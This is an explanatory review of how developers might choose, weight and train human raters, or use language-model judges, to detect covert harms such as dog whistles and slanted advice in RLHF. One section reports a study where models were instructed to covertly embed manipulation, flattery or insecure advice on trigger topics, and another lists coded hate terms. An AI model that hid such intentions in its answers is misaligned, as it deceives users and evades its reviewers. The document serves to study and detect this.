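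*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) drew on a much wider pool of 1,500 people from 75 countries. They had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies, so the dataset shows which models they preferred, not whether they noticed harm. Rankings varied by region, with one model seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall and another seven places higher among those in Africa. But random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of the regional variation may be noise.

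Kirk and colleagues also simulated giving different groups the power to choose a model for everybody. In the US sample, groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole population at least as well as those chosen by representative groups, but non-white people were worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see nothing wrong with an all-white pool.

Participants also rated how well the winning reply did on various qualities and how much each had influenced their choice. The two ratings were strongly correlated for most qualities but not for safety. Perhaps most replies were safe enough that safety didn't affect the choice, but a diverse pool may notice a problem and still choose on other grounds.

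Other evidence counts against treating demographic groups as types of rater. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose the preferable action in everyday scenarios, and their choices were similar across nationalities, ages and genders. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistently people rated harm. Rating harm consistently is different from noticing it, but a developer evidently can't find careful raters by filtering on age or politics.

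### Knowledge, identity or a representative sample?

The most direct approach is to recruit people who can show that they recognise the harm in question. To test for recognition of coded language, researchers could give applicants a mix of dog whistles and innocent uses of the same words, have them say what each sentence implies, and calculate each applicant's hit rate and false-alarm rate. A test for hidden advertising would need different items. In either test, applicants should also say whether the message or tactic is acceptable, so that researchers can exclude people who recognise it and approve.

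A test can only cover harms that the developer already knows about. Recruiting by identity is cruder, but it might bring in people who recognise things nobody thought to test for. Coyne connects this with standpoint epistemology, the philosophical view that people in a particular social position may be the only ones able to anticipate how a decision will harm them. For this purpose, a pool needs a wide range of people but doesn't have to match the population's proportions. The Black residents of Chicago who understood local gang signs are a good example, although they knew the signs because they came from the community, and Black raters from another city might have understood them no better than the students did.

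A representative sample is much less useful when few people have the relevant knowledge. If 1% of the population understands a code, a randomly chosen panel of five will include someone who understands it only about 5% of the time. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten such people, but the majority would outvote them. Representative samples are better for finding out what the public thinks of a text once people understand it.

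A developer could make better use of the few informed raters by sending outputs about immigration to people who passed a test on that subject, and financial advice to people who know about savings accounts. But routing by topic fails when the topic doesn't reveal the risk. A newsletter article on car break-ins doesn't appear to need an expert on ethnic insinuation, so the developer would also have to send the experts either outputs that an ordinary rater had flagged or a random sample.

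The developer then has to decide what to do with a minority's answers. It can at least store each rater's answer separately, which takes almost no extra work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* goes further and suggests giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects them.

The affected group's choices might need a large weight. Suppose 10% of raters belong to the group and notice an insinuation 80% of the time, while the rest notice it 8% of the time. About 15% of all raters would notice it, just short of the 18% required in the savings example. Counting each group member's choice one and a half times would be enough to reverse the reward model's preference. If the harmful output were more appealing and the threshold were 36%, each of their choices would have to count nearly six times. The weight would also apply to their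 tastes in style and length, unless the developer asked about harm separately.

Coyne describes two more flexible methods. In "jury learning", software models each rater individually, and the developer decides which people or groups determine the verdict and in what proportions. The other method gives priority during training to the groups whose preferences the model currently fits worst. That would help a group with a consistent objection, but it can't help if the group's members missed the harm too.

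### Which raters for which purpose?

The right choice of raters also depends on whether they stand in for the developer, supply evidence or represent the public. Coyne calls these the extension, evidence and authority models, and argues that each needs its own way of choosing raters and combining their answers. Applied to covert harm, the scheme looks roughly like this:

| Role of the rater | Example question | Suitable raters | How to combine answers |
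|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this output break our policy? | People who judge as the developer would | Majority vote |
| Evidence about a fact | What does "cosmopolitan financiers" imply? | People with relevant knowledge | Majority vote among those people |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people here find this offensive? | A representative sample | Keep the percentage who say yes |
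| Authority | Should a chatbot be allowed to write this? | A random, representative sample | A fair voting rule |

Selecting raters for agreement with researchers makes sense only under the extension model. Coyne criticises OpenAI for selecting raters this way while also asking applicants which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, because asking this assumes that raters are independent sources of evidence. OpenAI could reply that its researchers wanted raters to track real harm, and Coyne accepts that a developer may adopt this goal. But then OpenAI should have chosen raters for their ability to recognise harm, even when they disagreed with the researchers.

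Nvidia's removal of outliers is reasonable if the question has a correct answer that most raters know. It is a poor way to learn what a community thinks, because the disagreement is part of the answer, or to detect a code that few people recognise. Coyne considers a majority vote on facts defensible partly because of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each voter is right more often than wrong. If only 15% of raters notice a harm, a larger panel makes the majority more likely to miss it.

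Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate questions, each with its own raters and rules. Covert harm seems to need at least two questions. People with relevant knowledge could first explain what the newsletter paragraph implies about the Mill Road flats, and a representative sample of the public could then decide whether a chatbot should write such things. Courts do something similar when expert witnesses explain the evidence and a randomly chosen jury gives the verdict. The public would still decide, but they would know about the insinuation before they voted.

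Coyne acknowledges that splitting the task leaves open how much each answer should count in the final reward. A developer might also advertise its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while quietly removing those who disagree with it. Coyne warns that this would make the developer look less responsible for harmful outputs than it is.

### Cost, burden and politics

Better panels cost more. To save money, OpenAI had most of its InstructGPT comparisons labelled by only one person each, so panels of five would have needed nearly five times as many ratings. Aroyo and colleagues report a median rating time of two minutes per conversation. Having 104 people spend two minutes on each of the 40,476 comparisons in Nvidia's dataset would take about 140,000 hours.

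Smaller projects are affordable, however. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so wages for all 1,500 participants came to roughly £16,000, or about £2 per conversation, which is very little for a large developer. Finding people who know a particular code would cost more, so it makes sense to reserve them for flagged outputs and random checks.

Routing also concentrates unpleasant work on the people the text is about. If a developer sends every suspected insinuation about Black people to Black raters, those raters will spend their working day reading such text. Casper and colleagues note that evaluating outputs can be emotionally demanding even for ordinary raters, and Kirk and colleagues point out that the people who provide feedback typically don't share in the profits. A developer can ease the burden by paying more, letting people decline subjects,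 and employing community experts only to settle disputed cases. It could also give more of the work to outsiders whose knowledge has been tested.

The objection about politics is harder to answer, because somebody has to decide which phrases count as codes and who counts as informed. If a test assumes that "inner city" is code for "black", people who dispute that will see the test as a political filter. Their complaint would be reasonable if the developer hired whoever flagged the most text, since that would favour people who suspect hidden meanings everywhere. In a fairer test, candidates would say how particular audiences understand a phrase, and the examples would include innocent uses and come from more than one political camp. The choice of examples would still introduce some bias, but outsiders could inspect it if the developer published the test.

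If a single flag is enough to reject an output, one rater with a grudge can block every favourable mention of a party or religion. Casper and colleagues warn that individual raters may deliberately corrupt the data. Requiring a short written reason for each flag, and having a second person check it, would make this harder. It would also let a lone rater who has recognised a code explain it.

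## What has training raters achieved?

Few people already know a given code, so many developers would rather train the raters they have. Raters who have never seen the phrase "cosmopolitan financiers" may learn its history, and those who knew it but were reading quickly may learn to consider who is speaking and to whom. Training can also make raters warier, so that they flag more of everything, or bring their answers closer to the developer's guidelines.

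More knowledge and better attention should increase sensitivity, because they help raters tell an insinuation from an ordinary remark. Agreement with the guidelines helps only with harms that the guidelines cover. Wariness makes raters flag more harmful texts but also more harmless ones, so researchers have to test people on both kinds to tell wariness from better judgment.

### Telling raters who is speaking

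One well-known experiment tried to correct the opposite mistake, flagging harmless text. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. Speakers of African American English consider the first sentence harmless. They also trained a classifier on a popular set of crowdworkers' labels. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not considered offensive, the classifier labelled 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

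They then tested whether extra information would change how people label such tweets. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each of three groups. One group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw a program's guess at its dialect, and 81 saw the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. These are the answers for tweets in African American English:

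| Information shown | Offensive to anyone: yes | Offensive to anyone: maybe | Offensive to you: yes | Offensive to you: maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 26.9% | 12.5% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 23.2% | 12.8% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 18.0% | 15.0% |

If "yes" counts as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5, the average for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when workers saw either the dialect or the author's likely race. The average for "offensive to you" fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when workers saw the author's likely race, but seeing the dialect made no significant difference.

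However, the workers got both a label and instructions explaining that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, with the suffix "-ass" as an example. Some workers may have understood the tweets better, while others may have just followed the hint. Sap and colleagues add that people may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three-quarters of the workers were white.

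The experiment doesn't show whether sensitivity rose. The sample deliberately included tweets that earlier workers had labelled as toxic, and the published averages combine them with the harmless ones. If workers had also begun to excuse real abuse in African American English, the averages would have fallen too. The drop probably came largely from fewer false alarms, but the experiment had no independent answer key to confirm this.

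A short note can change people's ratings without a training course, which is encouraging for detecting covert harm. But the workers who flagged "his ass" had already noticed the word and only needed a reason to disregard it. If a rater misses the insinuation about the Mill Road flats, somebody else would have to find it before attaching a note. A developer with a program that could do this for every insinuation would hardly need the rater. A note that applies to every output, such as the name of the bank that runs the chatbot, is more practical.

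Notes that give raters a reason to be suspicious could also cause false alarms. If every use of "inner city" came with a warning that the phrase can be code for "black", raters would probably flag some harmless articles, such as ones about bus routes.

### Teaching history

*The Marley Hypothesis* found a correlation between historical knowledge and perceptions of racism. In *Ignoring history, denying racism*, Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2019) taught people about the history of US housing policy, and those who had the lesson acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group. This is better evidence than the correlation that knowledge affects perception, because the researchers supplied the knowledge.

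The original correlation has held up less well. *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* reports two replications at a different kind of institution in another region. In both, White and Black participants did not differ significantly in their knowledge of historical racism, so knowledge could not explain why they perceived different amounts of racism. The replications weaken the theory behind the teaching experiment but don't contradict the experiment itself, because neither tested a lesson.

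Even if the lesson reliably works, acknowledging systemic racism is different from recognising an insinuation in a paragraph. People who have just learned how governments segregated housing have good reason to see more racism in housing today, but they might give the same answers if the lesson had made them readier to see racism everywhere. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the lesson with texts about housing, only some of which contain insinuations.

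The social work students who labelled tweets from Chicago for Patton and colleagues took a much longer course, which included local history, but they still flagged far less aggression than the community experts, who had grown up with the gestures. Nobody tested the students before the course, so it may still have taught them a great deal.

### Better judges or warier ones?

The largest body of research on this kind of training concerns false news. Its main idea is "inoculation", which means showing people weak examples of manipulation so that they resist the real thing later. In a browser game called *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes running a fake news site and learn to use techniques such as impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues,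 2022) presents five short videos based on the same principle.

Some of this training might help with covert harm. One of the false posts in the tests blames the Bitcoin exchange rate on "a small group of rich bankers". Somebody who has learned to recognise that as a conspiracy theory might also object to "cosmopolitan financiers", even without knowing the phrase's antisemitic history.

Early studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about Covid found that people trusted false headlines less after playing, and concluded that the games worked. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of these studies. Two of the five had left true headlines out of their main analysis, so they couldn't show whether players had become better at telling true headlines from false ones or just trusted all headlines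 less.

The reanalysis measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve. This is roughly the chance that a reader trusts a randomly chosen true headline more than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A reader who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In one study, the average rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among people who played *Bad News* and from 0.70 to 0.71 among people who played Tetris, and neither change was statistically significant.

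Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then combined 13 experiments, eight with a game about misinformation and five with Tetris or no game. The table shows the average changes between the tests before and after, in standard deviations:

| What changed | Misinformation game | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell true from false | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = 0.61) |
| Tendency to call any headline false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = 0.01) |

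The games made people more suspicious, but there was no clear sign that they made people better judges. One of the five studies found a slight improvement, but its only two true headlines were about Donald Trump's plan for a border wall and the date of Brexit. Participants already rated these 6.1 out of 7 for reliability on average, and a game was unlikely to make anyone doubt them. The false headlines were much less obvious, so greater suspicion could lower only their ratings, which would look like better judgment. A test of raters would have the same flaw if its insinuations were subtle and its harmless texts were all on an obviously harmless topic, such as baking.

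Comparing the changes in the two kinds of headline can also mislead. Suppose a reader flags 50% of false headlines and 16% of true ones, which is a d′ of about 1. After a course, the reader flags 69% and 31%. The hit rate rose by 19 points and the false-alarm rate by only 15, which looks like progress, but d′ is still about 1. Higham explains in a separate article that researchers have reported better discernment where there was none because they relied on differences between average ratings. He recommends the area under the curve instead.

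An independent team reached the same conclusion with new data. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications that groups of psychology students ran at the University of Victoria, with 353 participants in total. The students used 24 false tweets and eight true ones, all updated for Canada. After participants played *Bad News*, their belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in the true ones by 0.51. They didn't get better at telling true tweets from false ones, and a Bayesian comparison of the two groups after play favoured "no difference" by about eight to one.

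Researchers who support inoculation have since replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general.

The two analyses disagree less about discrimination than they seem to. The earlier one found a difference of 0.08, with a 95% range of very roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so it can't rule out a modest improvement that a larger analysis would detect. They do contradict each other on suspicion, which clearly increased in the earlier analysis.

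In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford notes that all 33 experiments come from the inoculation researchers' own group. If the false headlines in those experiments share a giveaway that real misinformation lacks, people could learn to spot it without getting better at spotting misinformation elsewhere, and a large number of participants would not prevent this. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw and now thinks inoculation is more likely to work, but also cites another independent study in which people became more sceptical and no better at telling true from false.

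A developer shouldn't assume that a similar course would make raters more sensitive to covert harm. General wariness might also have little effect on preference ratings, because a rater who becomes slightly more suspicious of both newsletter paragraphs will still choose the same one. Wariness affects the choice only if one output makes the rater more suspicious than the other does, for example by merely mentioning new families. The reward model might then learn to penalise all articles about newcomers, even welcoming ones.

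### Practice with answers

Training seems to work better when people practise on examples and find out whether they were right. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues tested this in six experiments in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (2024). In the first, 191 people rated 12 posts, played the game *Bad News* and rated 12 new posts. Half of them learned after each new post whether it was real and which technique it used. A week later, everybody rated the first 12 posts again, which nobody had been given answers for.

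People who had only played the game trusted the false posts slightly less than before (by 0.14 standard deviations) and the real ones about as much. Compared with them, the feedback group's trust in false posts fell by 0.56 standard deviations and its trust in real posts rose by 1.03. A general increase in suspicion can't explain this, because trust in real posts rose.

However, each set contained only three real posts. People also received praise only for ratings near the ends of the scale, so some may simply have learned to give more extreme ratings. Leder and colleagues tried other kinds of feedback in a second experiment, and report that signal detection analyses confirm their results. In four field tests inside the games, the benefit came mainly from better recognition of real news, though the researchers couldn't assign those players to groups at random.

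Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026), in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, left out the lesson about techniques altogether. Participants studied headlines labelled as true or false, then classified others and found out immediately whether they were right. Training used 64 headlines and gave no advice on what to look for. The results of three experiments with a total of 1,135 people were mixed:

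- In the first, with 214 people, training improved discrimination, but the evidence was weak.
- The second, with 483 people, added badges for good performance, and the effect shrank. The headlines became harder as training went on, so the badges may have discouraged people by showing them that they were getting worse.
- The third, with 438 people, began with the hardest headlines. Discrimination improved again, this time with strong evidence.

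The researchers had reasons to doubt that explicit rules would help. In an earlier study, 327 Americans judged headlines well above chance, yet they reported using a rule they could describe for only 6% of their judgments. Some popular rules are also unreliable. Inoculation courses warn against emotional language, but an analysis of 141,208 Covid headlines from reputable outlets found that 52% evoked negative feelings, so people who apply this rule faithfully will distrust a lot of accurate news.

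Leder's team includes developers of the inoculation games, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham are their main critics, but both groups found that practice can improve discrimination when people are shown the correct answers. That agreement makes such practice the most promising method for raters. For instance, a trainer could teach the Swedish code word "enrich" by mixing sentences that use it to mean crime by immigrants with sentences about enriching soil, and having raters explain each one before seeing the answer.

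But training raters to notice covert harm is harder than training them to judge headlines, because somebody can usually check whether a headline is true. Feedback depends on the trainer's answer key, so if the trainer has missed an insinuation, a rater who catches it will learn that flagging it was a mistake.

### Teaching raters to follow a rule

Developers might also train raters to apply a particular standard when they compare outputs. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple computer game in which researchers can calculate the right answer. A delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants watched pairs of short routes and chose the route they preferred from each pair.

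The researchers tried to move people towards judging a route either by the points it earned during the clip or by how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, a standard based on what economists call regret. A route that picks up a coin but heads away from the destination might beat another route on points but be judged worse on regret.

In the first experiment, people saw the relevant number beside each route. Nobody told them to use it, but they chose the route with the better number significantly more often than a control group did, with about 40 people in each group. A rating form that displayed facts such as a chatbot's owner might have a similar effect, although a number that directly ranks two routes is far more helpful than the name of the bank that owns a chatbot.

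Next, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the numbers, gave them practice with feedback, and asked them to judge 50 pairs without being shown that number. Each group had only ten people, but training moved their choices significantly towards the standard they had learned (p < 0.01). When other groups learned a standard in the delivery game and then judged routes in a new game with a spaceship, training in points earned still had a significant effect, but training in regret did not. Regret is harder to calculate, and people who learned it reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people's choices were also fairly close to the regret standard, which left less room for improvement.

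Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people towards judging by points earned (p < 0.05). A question about better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage one standard significantly encouraged a different one. Developers should test a new question before relying on it, even when its meaning seems obvious.

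Of the training studies described here, only this one measured how training affected the reward function learned from people's choices, the game's equivalent of a reward model. In the original game, choices made by people trained in regret more often led to near-optimal driving. People trained in points earned had followed their standard just as faithfully, but the reward function learned from their choices performed comparatively badly. In the spaceship game, both kinds of training led to better reward functions, even though training in regret hadn't measurably changed people's choices.

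With ten people per group, some of these differences may be due to chance, but they suggest that following a rule more closely doesn't guarantee a better reward model. The researchers had also given participants every fact they needed by teaching them what each object in the game was worth. But a rater who faithfully applies the rule "reject outputs that insinuate something about a minority" still has to recognise the insinuation.

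### What lasts and what carries over

The effects of a single session often fade. In one of the experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, *Bad News* players were warier immediately after the game, but not significantly so nine weeks later. In another, players were still warier after 13 weeks, but they had also taken tests immediately after the game and after one and five weeks, and repeated testing evidently acts as a reminder. The better discrimination in Leder and colleagues' first experiment was still present after a week, when the experiment ended.

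Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises research on follow-up sessions to misinformation training. After training with videos, a booster designed to strengthen people's memory of the lesson preserved the whole effect for 30 days. The benefits were less certain after training with texts or a game, where groups that received boosters didn't do significantly better. Memory was the best predictor of how long the protection lasted. Raters who work every week could easily have a short refresher, unlike people who play a game once.

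People can also apply some of what they learn to new examples. Leder's participants did better on posts whose answers they had never seen, and Faunalytics reports that people recognised unfamiliar misinformation. But the new posts in Leder's experiment used the same six techniques that the game had taught. This is like teaching somebody the code "remigration" and then testing them on new sentences that contain it. Recognising "suburban gang" after learning only "remigration" would be much more impressive, because a rater can't deduce one phrase from the other, though they might acquire a general habit of asking why a writer chose an odd word.

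None of the training experiments described here tested raters on new codes. Munir and colleagues ran the experiment that came closest to testing covert harm in ordinary text. Their participants rated implicitly hateful posts as more harmful after reflecting on their own experience, but the experiment included no harmless posts and no later test.

### A trial that would settle the question

A better trial would randomly assign working raters to four groups. One would receive the usual instructions, and another would also get a general warning about covert harm. A third would have a lesson on particular codes and tactics, and the fourth would practise on examples of the same codes and tactics with feedback. The group given the warning would show how much of any improvement comes from raters being more alert.

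All the raters would then return to their normal work. Without telling them, the researchers would mix 40 test items into the ordinary comparisons, 20 with a covert harm in one of the outputs and 20 without. After every comparison, test or ordinary, raters would say whether either output was harmful and explain why in a few words, so the test items wouldn't stand out. The researchers would use the explanations to identify lucky guesses like those in Kruk and colleagues' dog-whistle test.

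Each harmful item would have a harmless version with the same suspicious features. For example, the harmful version might say that break-ins began when new families moved into the Mill Road flats, while the harmless version says that the new families have started a neighbourhood watch. In another pair, a chatbot might recommend its owner's savings account after hiding the fees, or because the account is the cheapest. Each rater would see only one version of an item. A rater who flagged every mention of newcomers or banks would then have as many false alarms as hits. People with relevant knowledge, including members of the groups concerned, would write the answer key before the trial, and the researchers would set aside items on which those people disagreed.

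Half of the harmful items would use codes and tactics from the lesson, and half would use new ones. The researchers would swap the two halves for some raters, in case one was easier. They would also draw the items from a large pool, because a result based on 40 fixed items might depend more on the items than on the training. In one experiment, *Bad News* made people warier about one set of headlines but not another.

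The trial would need more people than most of these experiments had, but the number is realistic. Suppose untrained raters have a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, which is a d′ of about 0.5. Suppose also that a good course raises the hit rate to 41% without adding false alarms, which raises d′ to 0.8. If raters' real abilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 65 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting an equally large improvement on new codes alone would take about 100 per group, because each rater would see only half as many relevant items.

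To measure how long the effects of training last, the researchers would test some raters after a week and others after three months. Testing the same people twice would be cheaper, but the first test might refresh their memory of the training. The trial would need 800 raters, with 100 in each of four groups at each date, whereas Nvidia used more than 6,400 for one dataset. At two minutes per item, the hidden test would take the raters about 1,100 hours in total.

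In the last stage, each group would compare the same few thousand new pairs, and the researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's choices. They would then check how often each model scored a harmful text above its harmless version, and whether it penalised innocent mentions of newcomers. Even a modest improvement could matter. In the earlier savings example, if the share of raters who notice the slant rose from 15% to 25%, the slanted answer would win 46.3% of comparisons instead of 51.8%, and its reward would fall from slightly above the fair answer's to slightly below it.

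A developer could use the results to decide what to pay for. If practice helped only with the codes it covered, the developer would have to keep updating the examples as language changed. If raters given the warning flagged as many harmful outputs as those given the lesson but raised more false alarms, raters would need to be taught the facts as well as warned. And if trained raters flagged more harmful outputs but still preferred them, so that the reward model hardly changed, the developer would do better to collect harm ratings separately than to pay for a longer course.

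## Can AI models notice what human raters miss?

A developer who can't find or train enough alert raters could give part of the work to a language model. One option is AI feedback, in which the model compares the two newsletter paragraphs and the reward model learns from its choice. Anthropic described a version of this in 2022, called "Constitutional AI". The other option is to have a model write a critique, a short note about possible problems, and let a person decide whether the note is right. AI feedback depends on the model's final judgment, whereas a critique can be useful even if the model is often wrong, as long as the rater can tell good notes from bad ones.

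*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a way to combine models and human experts in content moderation. Models decide the easy cases, and in hard cases, which involve cultural context or ambiguous intent, they supply reasons to a human expert. But covert harm usually looks like an easy case, so an article about car break-ins won't reach an expert unless the model has already detected the insinuation.

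### Coded language

Kruk and colleagues gave their dog-whistle test to both language models and crowdworkers. Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a sentence contained a dog whistle 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the workers. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it caught about 90% of the sentences with dog whistles and wrongly flagged about 20% of the others. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.1, compared with roughly 0.9 for the workers.

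GPT-4 was much worse at explaining what it had flagged than at flagging it. By the same calculation, it gave the right meaning for only about 27% of the coded sentences, slightly more than the workers' 22%, although the workers could choose from a list and the model had to write its own definition. Models sometimes flagged the right sentence because of another provocative word in it. With a few examples in the prompt, Google's Gemini got the meaning right for almost three-quarters of the coded sentences.

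Those models are outdated, but more recent studies also find that performance depends heavily on what the prompt contains. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on the language of two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. Doctoral researchers who study these groups had marked which of 3,050 words from each forum were in-group language. The best model, Llama 3.3, reached an F1 of 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. Many Incels terms share a few building blocks, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", and without those terms the best Incels score fell to 71.0%.

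Llama 3.3 also defined in-group terms, and the experts checked its definitions. When the prompt contained only the term and a general explanation of in-group language, 44.7% of the definitions for Incels were correct. With full instructions and ten posts that used the term, 90.3% of the definitions for Incels and 73.5% of those for Stormfront were correct. But example posts don't help with every code. "KLASP" is an acronym for a Ku Klux Klan motto, and nobody could work out from context what the letters stand for. "Apache" refers to a meme that mocks transgender people, but all ten example posts were about helicopters. A model that judges a newsletter paragraph wouldn't have example posts unless the developer had already singled out the phrase.

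People also use codes for much milder purposes. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected Google Maps reviews in which Chinese speakers disguise their complaints. "Newspaper eat" translates Chinese syllables that sound like "not tasty" when said quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 92% of the coded reviews, but only 67% of the reviews it flagged were actually coded. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 79%, and 77% of its flags were correct.

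The most recent models also benefit from a list of things to look for. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that explains eleven ways of disguising a message, such as misspelling a word, replacing it with emoji or giving an innocent phrase a new meaning. On 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, the list raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 78.5% to 84.3%. The published averages imply that its hit rate rose from about 60% to 77%, its false-alarm rate from about 7% to 10%, and its d′ from roughly 1.7 to 2.0. The gains for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 were smaller.

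Most dog whistles give familiar wording a new meaning, and GPT-5.4 had trouble with these even with the list, catching 71% of posts that contained them, compared with 56% without it. With the list, it caught 95% of posts containing codes that follow a fixed rule, such as numbers that stand for letters. So a model like this would probably detect "88" more easily than "remigration". An incomplete list can also be worse than none, since two of the four older lists in the comparison made GPT-5.4 less accurate than it was without a list.

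Recognising a code is not enough to identify harm, because many codes are harmless. Firoozfar and colleagues point out that marginalised people use them to discuss sensitive subjects without triggering automated filters.

### Ten hidden intentions

The savings advice that favours one bank contains no code. *Unknown Unknowns* tests automated detection of such problems across ten kinds of hidden intention, including commercial and political manipulation, false authority, flattery and insecure programming advice.

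To make the examples, the researchers instructed two small open models to work a hidden intention into their answers whenever a certain topic came up. For each kind of intention, they used 400 prompts, half of which contained the trigger topic. They labeled an answer harmful if the instructions had called for the hidden intention, and people checked the labels on a tenth of the data. The labels therefore don't depend on raters noticing the harm, which is an advantage over most studies of covert harm. But the manipulation was fairly overt, so the test is easier than detecting covert harm in real life.

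Larger models then acted as judges. The prompt either described the one intention to look for, described all ten, or asked about manipulation in general terms. Each cell gives the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the d′ calculated from them, which is approximate because the rates are averages over the ten kinds of intention.

| Judge | One intention described | All ten described | General question |
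|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88%, 10% (2.5) | 91%, 29% (1.9) | 80%, 19% (1.7) |
| GPT-5.4 | 82%, 11% (2.1) | 82%, 21% (1.7) | 73%, 10% (1.9) |
| o3 | 78%, 10% (2.1) | 67%, 13% (1.6) | 48%, 3% (1.8) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93%, 15% (2.5) | not tested | 98%, 66% (1.6) |

When asked only a general question, o3 missed more than half of the hidden intentions, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the harmless answers. Despite these different errors, the two models have a similar d′ and differ mainly in how readily they flag. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and o3 all flagged more when given descriptions of all ten intentions than when asked the general question, but d′ rose only for GPT-4.1. The descriptions made GPT-5.4 and o3 more suspicious but no better at judging, much as the misinformation games did with people.

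GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, didn't clearly beat GPT-4.1. Some false alarms may have been correct, because an answer could contain a different hidden intention from the one on its label, but this can't explain the misses. In its visible reasoning, Qwen's QwQ-32B often explained away manipulative answers as harmless.

All these d′ values are well above the 0.5 or less that people scored in the book experiment, though they weren't looking for manipulation.

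### When most alarms are false

Half of the answers in this test contained a hidden intention. In ordinary use, the share is presumably much lower, and this changes what a flag means. If p is the share of outputs that are harmful, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = hp/(hp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a developer uses GPT-4.1 to check 10,000 outputs, of which 100 contain a hidden intention, and describes that exact intention in the prompt. With a hit rate of 88%, the model catches 88 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless outputs. About 8% of its flags are therefore correct (88 of 1,078). The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the flags to be correct.

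Real rates can be lower than 1%. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese restaurant reviews and found coded language in 19 of them, or 0.35%. If hidden intentions were that rare, only about 3% of GPT-4.1's flags would be correct.

As with a panel of raters, the flags can still help to decide what an informed person should read, because about one flagged output in twelve would be harmful, compared with one in a hundred overall. Rejecting every flagged output automatically would be much worse, because the developer would throw away about eleven harmless outputs for each harmful one. In AI feedback, the false alarms become training data, and they do the most damage if they follow a pattern, such as a tendency to flag any mention of newcomers.

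### Reclaimed words

Writers sometimes use alarming words harmlessly. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed for use among themselves. Twenty-one members of these communities each looked at 100 posts containing one of three slurs. They decided whether the slur was derogatory and whether a moderation model should report the post, first imagining that the post's writer belonged to the group and then that the writer didn't.

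The annotators disagreed a lot, even though they belonged to the communities concerned. Krippendorff's alpha didn't exceed 0.33 for any question, and for reporting a post by a group member it was between 0.17 and 0.20. Alpha can be misleadingly low when almost everyone gives the same answer, which may be why it was −0.06 for reporting outsiders who use the n-word. But they also understood the same post differently. One annotator took a remark about wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

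Chance and colleagues then compared these answers with scores from the toxicity detector Perspective. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's score was much closer to the share of annotators who would report the post when they imagined an outsider had written it (an average gap of 0.14) than when they imagined a Black author (0.42). Perspective also gave a high identity-attack score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the post used the British slang word for cigarettes.

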